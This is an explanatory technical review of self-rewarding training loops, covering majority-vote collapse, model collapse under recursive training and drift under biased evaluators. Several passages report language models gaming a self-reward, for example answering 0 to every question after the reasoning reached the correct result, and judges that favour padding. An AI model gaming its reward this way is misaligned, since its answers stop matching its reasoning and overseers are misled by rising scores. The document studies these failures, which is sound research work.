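Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the majority-vote reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, calling it Self-Rewarded Training. This differs from Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, in which the model reads and grades its answers. Shafayat's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 16 problems at a time with 32 answers to each. Separate runs used 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past years of the American competition AIME, or 17,398 mostly competition-style problems known as DAPO. The test problems came from other competition papers.

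The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever set it trained on. On MATH and AIME, the same training with true answers reached essentially the same peak. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving. The self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model answered every prompt with 1, surrounded by random words. A small penalty on KL divergence throughout training did not prevent this. Accuracy also collapsed when the researchers trained on MATH for more than two passes, and when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on DAPO.

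The same thing happened outside mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote. Performance improved temporarily, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered 0 when asked how to prepare a sucrose solution with 100 grams of water. It also answered 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a given torque. Both answers earned the full reward because all the attempts agreed, even though the model's reasoning had already reached the correct results, 68.4 grams of sucrose and a speed of τ₀/k.

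*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case in mathematics. A model trained by majority vote correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, then gave 0 as its answer. In these examples the model could still solve the problem, but training had stopped it from basing its final answer on its reasoning, and nothing in the reward required the two to match.

The effect of majority-vote training also depends on what the model learned beforehand. Of the models Rahman and colleagues trained this way, only the one specialised in mathematics improved without collapsing. Llama 3.2 3B failed at first, but it could learn from majority votes once the researchers had trained it on worked-out reasoning, and it improved most when they had also trained it further on mathematical text.

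### Confidence as a reward

A model can also earn reward for being sure of itself, without any vote. One version uses the average log probability of the word fragments in an answer:

r(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where |y| is the number of fragments. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next fragment are from treating every possibility as equally likely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed these rewards together with majority voting and concluded that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution, shifting probability towards the answers it already prefers. This helps when the model's confidence coincides with correctness. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended on the starting model more than on engineering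 choices.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses, where the reward is the log probability of the whole answer, r(y) = log π(y), and each round penalises KL divergence from the current model. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal update makes each new probability proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. Applied to the example with the wrong majority, and treating each answer as a single possible output, this gives:

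| Round | 36 (wrong) | 42 (correct) | 40 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 61.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 9.1% | under 0.1% |

The order of the answers never changes. If 42 had started ahead, the same updates would have made the model more accurate.

The paper's main theorem covers the realistic case, where each round uses a limited sample of n pairs of answers. It bounds the share of prompts on which the model, after T rounds, still gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

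1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is 50% on half the prompts and 25% on the rest, κ₀ is 3. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a model that starts out unsure can still become confident.

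The theorem assumes that the model being trained is flexible enough to represent the ideal update. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the most likely answer has a probability of at least c and a log probability at least γ higher than that of the second most likely answer. The theorem therefore assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain.

The bound does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. A model that gives the wrong answer, 36, with 99% probability satisfies it as well as one that gives the right answer, 42. So does a model that answers 0 to every question with certainty. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". It explains why such a loop converges, but the loop converges on good answers only if the model's most probable answers were mostly good at the start.

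### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a model trained by majority vote can learn to solve problems on which its majority was wrong. This could not happen if voting only sharpened the answers to each problem separately. They trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps, with 256 problems per step and 16 answers to each. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a test set almost entirely separate from the training problems. Afterwards it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone.

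Their explanation is that each step adds up the gradients from every problem in the batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update raised expected accuracy on 82% of them because the gradients from the other problems outweighed those from the wrong labels.

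This works only if the wrong labels don't all push the model in the same direction. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the total of errors in the same direction grows in proportion to that number. Going from 16 problems to 256 therefore multiplies the total by 4 if the errors are unrelated and by 16 if they share a direction.

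To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted rewards based on true answers and measured how closely the resulting update matched the original one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and a negative number an opposing one. When about 20% of the rewards were wrong at random, the match stayed at 1. When a rule placed the same share of errors on the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, the match fell to 0.29, and with 31% of rewards wrong it fell to −0.13. Majority voting scored 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they measured. On one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, only 7.5% of the rewards from voting were wrong, and the errors were specific to each problem, unlike those of a judge that consistently prefers padded answers.

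These measurements describe single updates, but the two kinds of training gave different results over 20 steps. The share of MATH-500 problems on which the majority of 64 answers was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when training used majority votes, and to 84.5% when it used true answers. Errors from successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would.

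The study therefore helps explain the early gains that Shafayat and colleagues saw, but its runs were far too short to reach the stage at which their model collapsed. The two results are compatible, because a model that increasingly answers 0 makes the same error on every problem, and such errors don't cancel out, however large the batch.

### Repairs and how far they work

The simplest fix is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the small sample was enough to show when to stop. Stopping early preserves the model's gains but doesn't extend them.

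Training on easier problems postpones the collapse. The researchers kept only the third of DAPO problems on which the original model's attempts agreed most often, a selection that doesn't require true answers. Training on these problems showed no collapse in three passes, and accuracy became comparable to that from training with true answers on the full set. The researchers warn that longer training could still lead to collapse.

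Very small training sets can be safe because the model soon stops learning from them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave one consistent answer to nearly every problem. When all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, none is above average, so they no longer change the model. This protects the accuracy reached so far but also locks in any wrong answers.

#### Changing where the labels come from

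*Co-rewarding* describes three methods meant to make agreement harder to fake. In the first, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. The second takes the majority vote from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights follow those of the model in training. Each update keeps between 99% and 99.99% of the teacher's old weights and takes the rest from the current model, so a sudden change in the model's answers affects the labels only gradually. The third method combines the first two.

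The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B after training on about 14,100 DAPO problems, in per cent.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Teacher and rephrased questions | 81.6 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

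Rephrasing alone kept training stable on MATH, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. This makes sense because a model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to a rephrased question. Training with the slowly updated teacher stayed stable on both sets, although training with true answers still scored clearly higher on these harder tests. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, training with the teacher reached 94.0%, compared with 87.2% for training with true answers.

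The evidence is mixed on whether the teacher should be updated at all. Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the original model, which stabilised training with little loss of accuracy. But when Zhang and colleagues stopped updating their teacher, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 80.6% to 78.0%. Wilson and colleagues also found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that true answers would have produced. In this setting, an evaluator that lags behind the generator looks better than one that changes with it at every step, and probably better than one that never changes.

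#### Keeping answers varied, or adding outside information

Another approach is to add a term that rewards variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong this term must be in a simplified model of training on a single problem. The model is rewarded according to the probability that another attempt agrees, while the variety term pulls all possible answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, if the pull is weaker than 0.1, the answer that was most common at the start almost always stays in the lead. If it is stronger than about 0.28, all ten become equally likely, which is also useless. Between these values, the outcome depends on how dominant the leading answer already is, so a weaker pull can prevent collapse if it is applied early.

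Hwang and Hwang also proved that a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order. It can keep a correct answer from disappearing but can't move it ahead of a wrong majority answer. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but single attempts became less accurate. The bonus is therefore worthwhile only if something else can pick out the correct attempt.

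A reward can also depend on the reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that favours answers the earlier steps already point to. This should count against a model that works out 142 and then writes 0. With this reward, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached when the reward used the true answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, concludes that methods that stabilise training without outside information delay collapse but cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong. In the studies it covers, adding outside information worked better. True answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Checking the majority answer with the proof checker Lean gave an average score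 of 35.40 across nine tests, against 35.56 with true answers. A small amount of outside information can therefore help a lot, provided it covers the problems where the majority is likely to be wrong.

### From checkable answers to open-ended work

These experiments show that a training loop can raise its own reward while accuracy collapses, and the answer key makes it possible to tell when the collapse happens. Essays and advice have no answer key, so people would have to judge the output throughout training to see the same divergence. The figure of 400 to 600 steps doesn't generalize to such tasks, since it varies with the model and the problems even within mathematics.

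Majority voting is hard to apply to open-ended work because, as He et al. point out, many general tasks lack a suitable criterion for it. Some methods instead group answers by meaning and reward those in the largest group, which assumes that good answers resemble one another. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same answer, but two good essays on one subject may have little in common, so rewarding agreement could make writing more uniform long before any collapse. Rewards based on confidence need no final answer and work on any text, but they would strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

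A judge that reads the whole answer would presumably give a low score to an essay consisting only of the figure 0, so a loop with such a judge is unlikely to fail in the same crude way. A more plausible risk is a feature that raises the judge's score on every prompt, such as length or a confident tone. When Wilson and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf reward model on mathematics problems, its errors pointed in the same direction across problems far more than majority voting's did. The update still matched the true one closely, at 0.98, but a larger batch would not remove the remaining error. Such shared errors could well be larger on tasks where quality depends partly on style, and measuring them would require asking people.

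## How is this drift like model collapse, and how does it differ?

When a reward for agreement trains a model to answer 0 to every question, the model's answers lose nearly all their variety. Model collapse also destroys variety, but the cause is repeated training on model output, and it happens even when nothing scores that output. The mathematics of collapse is simple enough to work through by hand, and it gives a baseline for judging drift, since an evaluator doesn't cause losses that occur without one.

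### Copying without choosing

Suppose real data follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has only a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw n samples, fit a new curve to them, draw n samples from the new curve, and repeat. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, uses the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. The fitted variance is therefore too small on average, by a factor that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give as (n−1)/n. After k rounds the expected variance is

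E[σ²_k] = ((n−1)/n)^k · σ²_0

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by n−1 instead of n removes this bias, but the curve still collapses. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. Repeatedly multiplying by such factors tends to shrink a number. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. With n = 100, a typical run loses nearly two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average across runs at its starting value.

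In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated 10,000 runs of a similar process in which the mean was known and only the variance had to be estimated. The share of runs with less than 5% of the original variance rose from about 10% after 100 rounds to over 70% after 500. Yet in at least one run, the variance exceeded 10,000 times the original. Xu and colleagues argue that the typical run matters more than the average across runs, because a developer trains a language model only once.

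In text, rare words disappear first. A word that appears once in every 2,000 words has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a later model that learns only from that sample can't bring it back. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that the expected chance that two randomly drawn words differ shrinks by the same factor as the variance, (n−1)/n per round. Eventually only one word remains. Each word's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original distribution, so common words usually survive, but only because they started with a larger share.

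Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought model collapse to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original data. They say errors can come from chance in sampling, from a model's inability to represent the data, and from training that doesn't find the best fit.

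They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on encyclopedia text and then trained each new generation on text written by the one before. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text it would never have produced. They also became worse at predicting real text, but the decline was slight when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The run that included original data made ten passes over its training data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

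### What real data changes

In the purest form of this loop, each generation's output replaces all earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that data usually accumulate, since older data on the internet remain available after a model is trained.

The effect of accumulation is easiest to see when estimating the mean of a bell curve with a known variance of 1. A fit to n samples misses the mean of the curve they came from by a random error with variance 1/n. If each new sample replaces the last, these errors add up, and after t rounds the total variance of the error is t/n. If the samples accumulate instead, round t's batch makes up only 1/t of the data and moves the estimate only 1/t as far, so it adds 1/(t²n). The total is

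(1/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds about 1.64/n. After 100 rounds, the error is 100/n with replacement and 1.63/n with accumulation, even though real samples then make up just 1% of the data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression and tested the idea on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Test error rose with every generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. An entirely synthetic data set that grew at the same rate still led to worse models, though more slowly, so the old data mattered as well as the quantity. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that an anchor for this purpose must be fixed but need not be human. With images of faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

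Turgeman and Tirer consider what happens when fresh real data also keep arriving but cannot be distinguished from synthetic data. In their Gaussian model, any fixed share of real data above zero eventually brings the estimates back to the true values. A declining share also works if it falls slowly enough, but a decline proportional to 1/t is too fast. If all data after the initial real samples are synthetic, the estimates never fully recover. However, with 100 initial real samples and all data kept, the expected variance stays above 98% of the true value.

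However, the error can take a long time to shrink. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, it shrinks as fast as it would with real data alone. In the same model with equal batches, halving the average squared error in the mean then takes about twice as many rounds in total, compared with about 32 times as many when 90% of the data is synthetic.

#### Disagreement over the word

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some authors count any increase in error over training on real data as collapse, others only an increase without limit, and others a loss of variety or of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had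 risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Whether a model appears to collapse also depends on whether one measures the average across runs or a typical run. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that repeated Gaussian fitting almost always settles at a finite distance from the original distribution, although earlier work had shown that the average distance grows without limit. The variance still goes to zero unless the data set grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. *Model non-collapse* (2025) also finds no consensus on what "collapse" means. It studies the task of estimating how often each of a set of outcomes occurs, and shows that a steady supply of real samples prevents collapse in that setting under every accepted definition.

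Schaeffer and colleagues think future models are unlikely to fail catastrophically, but they expect some rare material to be lost. In the simplest model, the time until only one outcome remains grows with the sample size and the variety of the data. They calculate that, for text on the scale of the internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing. Suresh and colleagues likewise find that frequent words last a long time. A word that occurred 1,000 times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

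These reassuring figures depend on very large samples, whereas Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop trained on only a few thousand preference pairs in each round. But such loops usually run for only a few rounds, so errors due to chance have little time to build up. If a loop goes wrong quickly, selection is a more likely cause.

### How selection changes the arithmetic

Much synthetic material enters a training set because someone chose it. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for a prompt, and a public data set called JourneyDB collects the ones that users picked to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse such loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round the current model produces K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking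 candidate x follows the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two options to K:

P(pick x) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

where r is the reward, a number for how much the user likes an output.

When K is large, the sum is close to K times the average of exp(r) over everything the model produces. About K · p_t(x) of the candidates are copies of output x, where p_t(x) is its probability in round t. Multiplying the number of copies by the chance of picking each one gives the probability of x in the next model:

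p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r))

The average is the same for every output, so the change in the ratio between two outputs depends only on the gap in their rewards. If two outputs start equally common and their rewards differ by 0.2, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred one by exp(0.2), or 1.22. After 10 rounds the odds are 7.4 to 1, a share of 88%, and after 20 rounds the share is 98%. With only two candidates at a time, the change takes about twice as long, and the preferred output reaches 73% after 10 rounds and 88% after 20.

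After t rounds, the original probability has been multiplied by exp(t · r(x)) and rescaled. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/t would give the same result. Twenty rounds of selection therefore match a single training run with a penalty weight of 0.05, and each further round weakens the equivalent penalty. If r is the model's own log probability, the rule squares the probabilities in every round, as in one of the self-rewarding examples above.

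The loop stops changing once all remaining outputs have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that it ends with only the top-scoring outputs from the original model, in their original proportions to one another. When nobody selects, variety is lost by chance alone, and an output that starts at 1% of the total has a 1% chance of being the only one left. Selection raises that output to half of the total after 23 rounds if its reward is 0.2 higher than every other output's and the samples are large.

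#### Errors in the reward

Nothing in the rule separates a good reason for a high score from a bad one. Write the evaluator's reward as r = q + b, where q is the value people would give an output and b is the evaluator's error. If both stay fixed, then

p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · exp(t · q(x)) · exp(t · b(x))

so the loop amplifies the error exactly as it amplifies quality. Suppose people would score an exact answer 0.1 higher than a padded one, but the evaluator overrates padding by 0.3. The padded answer now leads by 0.2, and if the two start equally common it takes 88% of the output within 10 rounds. Had the evaluator overrated padding by only 0.05, the exact answer would still have won, though at half the proper speed. A small error can therefore be harmless where the difference in quality is large and decisive where two answers are nearly as good as each other.

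Larger samples don't correct this error, because it always points the same way. In a co-adapting loop the error can also change from round to round, and the exponent is then the sum of the errors so far. Errors that vary at random partly cancel in that sum, but if the evaluator increasingly favours the generator's habits, each round adds a larger error. Ferbach and colleagues saw amplification in practice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. When they selected generated pictures by a classifier's confidence, biases emerged in the output.

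#### Real data against a biased choice

Real data limits this shift, but less effectively than it limits shifts caused by chance. The table applies the rule for many candidates to the two equally common outputs with a reward gap of 0.2. It assumes batches of equal size and reference data split evenly between the two outputs.

| Training data for each new model | Preferred output after 20 rounds | In the long run |
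|---|---|---|
| Selected outputs only | 98% | 100% |
| Selected outputs added to all earlier data | 63% | 100% |
| 90% selected outputs, 10% reference data | 78% | 79% |
| 50% selected outputs, 50% reference data | 55% | 55% |

Accumulating data bounds the error from sampling but only slows selection. The slowdown is large, with the preferred output needing several million rounds to pass 95%, but self-rewarding loops typically don't get it because they train each model on the newest pairs. A fixed share of reference data limits the effect of selection, but the loop never returns to 50%, whereas in Turgeman and Tirer's model the same kind of supply removes the error entirely.

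Whether 50% is the right target depends on why the preferred output scores higher. If it really is better, reference data holds back an improvement. Human text shows a model what people write, which may differ from what they would choose. Adding it to the training data therefore corrects an evaluator's preferences only by weakening all selection.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) add malicious users who pick pictures to spoil a rival company's model. The loop still moves towards what genuine users like if the malicious users' rewards correlate positively with those of genuine users. If the correlation is negative, the loop can fail to do so, and adding real data is not enough to prevent this. The same algebra applies to an honest but biased judge that does part of the selecting.

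### When people's preferences move too

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users want the same things in every round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions and that AI help makes people's work more alike. They represent each output as a list of numbers describing its features, and users' current preferences as a second list describing how much they want each feature. The more closely the two lists match, the higher the reward. After every round, the users' list moves a small step towards the average features of the new model's output.

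Without reference data, the loop can settle on any single output. Once a model produces only aeroplanes and its users want only aeroplanes, both stop changing. With ten distinct kinds of picture, there are ten such end states, and an early lead can decide which one the loop reaches. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated user, selecting 5,000 of 10,000 generated pictures in each round. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, they rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats led to cats instead.

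The experiment is stronger evidence for selection than for the change in preferences. The simulated user wanted only aeroplanes from the start, and its preferences moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. Lock-in still occurred when Wei and colleagues varied that rate. However, their theory shows that when preferences can change, the winner may be something people didn't much want at first, provided that exposure has time to change their minds.

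With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same outcome. When 90% of each training batch came from the original pictures, all ten classes stayed close to their equal shares whether the user began with aeroplanes or cats. Under the experiment's settings, the proof that there is only one resting point allows roughly one synthetic picture in ten billion, while the experiment used one in ten. The result suggests that the loop is much more stable than the proof guarantees, but 20 rounds can't establish that no other resting point exists.

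The choice of reference data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted four classes to stay above 8% each. When half of each batch was an even mix of real pictures, all four ended up between 5.9% and 7.7%. When they chose real pictures that favoured the classes at risk, every class stayed above the threshold with real pictures making up just a third of the batch. The total cost was slightly higher because pictures of those classes were more expensive in the simulation.

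#### Human judgement as a moving standard

If people's judgement follows the model, it can stay close to the evaluator's verdicts even as the model, the evaluator and the judgement itself all change. At the resting point with only aeroplanes, users are completely satisfied, and an evaluator trained on their latest ratings would agree with them perfectly. Comparing those ratings with the same people's ratings from before the first round would show a large change.

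Older ratings are not necessarily better, though, because people can learn to appreciate a clearer style of explanation or come to see that an answer they used to like was shallow. Treating every change of taste as an error would fix the standard at an arbitrary date. But a developer who uses only current ratings cannot tell whether people like the model's answers because the model came to suit them or because they got used to it.

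This problem affects real utility less for some tasks. A program passes or fails its unseen tests regardless of what its readers have come to like. Essays and pictures are largely meant to please or persuade, so there may be no standard for them that is wholly independent of taste. Anyone claiming drift then has to specify whose judgement they mean and from what date.

### Telling the two processes apart

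Both processes narrow a model's output, so a measure of variety alone can't tell a developer which is at work. The causes and remedies differ:

| | Model collapse | Drift through selection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Chance in each finite sample | A bias that generator and evaluator share |
| Effect of larger samples | Slower collapse | Little or none |
| What the model loses | Rare outputs first, good or bad | Outputs the evaluator underrates, even common ones |
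| Visible symptoms | Worse prediction of real text, repetition, eventually nonsense | Rising scores and fluent answers that grow more alike |
| Keeping the original data | Bounds the error in simple models | Slows the shift |
| Adding fresh real data every round | Can bring the model back to the original distribution | Limits the shift without removing it |

The most practical difference is in the symptoms. An engineer who reads text garbled by model collapse knows that something has gone wrong, whereas drift can look like progress on the evaluator's scores. But a reward can also lead a model to produce nonsense, as majority voting did.

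A real loop usually contains both processes, and chance limits what selection can do. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the generator writes four answers to each prompt. If an excellent kind of answer has a 1% probability, it appears among the four only about 4% of the time, and the evaluator can't reward it when it doesn't appear. Each reward for a more common answer also makes the excellent kind rarer. The loop can therefore lose good answers even when the evaluator is accurate and would have ranked them above the others. In that case, sampling more answers per prompt would help more than improving the evaluator.

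## Where does the loop settle when the evaluator is biased or moving?

If an evaluator always prefers longer answers, nothing in its feedback stops the loop from lengthening them. If it also rejects answers for being too long, the loop can settle. Simple models can be used to calculate where it settles, most easily when the evaluator never changes.

### A fixed evaluator with a bias

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop whose generator is a linear regression. Each output y is a weighted sum of known inputs x plus random noise, and the task is to estimate the true weights, θ*. The first estimate comes from real data. In every later round, the fitted model generates synthetic data, a *verifier* accepts or rejects each item, and the next fit uses only the accepted items.

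The verifier has an approximate idea of the truth. It places the true weights within a distance r of a centre, θ_c, and accepts an item if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where xᵀθ_c is the output that the centre's weights predict, ‖x‖ is the size of the input and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias, and a smaller r makes it stricter. The generator receives only the yes or no.

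Filtering can reduce variance, the error due to chance, while adding bias. If the first estimate is too high by chance, the synthetic data are too high as well, but the verifier rejects more of the highest values, which brings the next estimate down. But if the verifier's centre is too high, the same process moves the estimate towards the wrong value.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 0, individual values have a standard deviation of 1, and the first estimate comes from 100 real values. The verifier accepts values between −1.85 and 2.15, so its centre is 0.15. If each round has unlimited synthetic data, the average squared error changes as follows:

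| Round | Error from chance | Error from the verifier's bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data only) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0012 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.0037 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0065 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0093 | 0.0106 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0171 | 0.0173 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The first round removes nearly a third of the error, but by round 4 the estimate is worse than before any synthetic training. A stricter verifier with the same centre, accepting only values from −0.85 to 1.15, would raise the error to 0.0122 in the first round. The loop ends at the verifier's centre however strict the verifier is, and strictness only changes how quickly it gets there.

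Yi and colleagues prove the general result for regression. After k rounds, the estimate θ_k satisfies

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

where the sum runs over the rounds j from 0 to k−1. Here p is the number of weights, σ² is the variance of the noise, n_j is the number of accepted items for each weight in round j, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks exponentially, so the starting point stops mattering. The second is the error due to chance, and it disappears if the samples keep growing. The estimate then converges to θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". The true weights θ* do not appear in the bound at all. Without a verifier there is no such pull towards a centre, and the loop is the unfiltered copying that leads to model collapse.

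The proof also covers a verifier that sets a limit on one side only. The estimate then never settles and eventually passes every bound on the other side. A comparable judge in a text loop would reject answers for being too short but never for being too long.

Increasing the number of samples from round to round removes only the error due to chance. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar loop in which a reward model decides which items to keep. If every round keeps the same number of items, n, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the generator falls short of the highest possible expected reward by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the number grows from round to round, the gap can close. In the paper's simplest example, where the generator's outputs and the reward both follow bell curves of equal width, the best plan doubles the data every round. But the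 reward in these results is the reward model's own score, so any bias in that score remains.

#### Simulations and images

Yi and colleagues simulated 60 rounds of the regression with a verifier centred one unit from the true weights, while the sample grew from 100 to 5,500 items. The estimate converged to the verifier's centre rather than the true weights, and it converged faster when the verifier was stricter. The proof uses inputs arranged for convenience, but the pattern was the same when they drew the inputs at random.

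They then tried the loop on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The generator started with only 500 real images. The verifier was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and the strongest version was trained with 60,000 real images. In each round, the researchers kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the classifier rated most real. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The best model reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality fell sharply. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

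The improvement therefore came from information that the verifier had and the generator lacked. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but produced no gain. A biased evaluator can still greatly help a generator with much less information, which is usually the case when a strong model grades a weak one. It is less clear what a model gains this way when it grades itself, since both roles are trained on the same data.

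Yi and colleagues also estimated how well the generator accounted for real test images, on a scale where lower is better. This score improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending near 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. The Fréchet distance kept improving, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the decline. The verifier had selected for realistic appearance and could not preserve variety, so the digits became sharper while the model covered the full range of handwriting less well.

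In a third experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the verifier kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written ones. Test scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Since the test used the same measure of word overlap as the verifier, it could not have detected a bias in that measure.

The theory assumes a single correct set of weights, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for natural language. It also assumes that each round discards the real data. Fresh real data would pull the loop part of the way back, as it does in the simple selection models.

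#### How accurate does a verifier have to be?

An earlier result seems more encouraging. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider one round in which a generator labels examples, a share p of its labels are wrong, and a verifier decides which examples to keep. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correctly labelled example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrongly labelled one. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on what remains is perfectly accurate if p is below

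p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and always wrong if p is above it. A verifier that keeps 80% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones has a threshold of two thirds, so the classifier learns the right rule even if 60% of the original labels were wrong. The threshold is the point at which wrong labels start to outnumber correct ones among the examples that survive.

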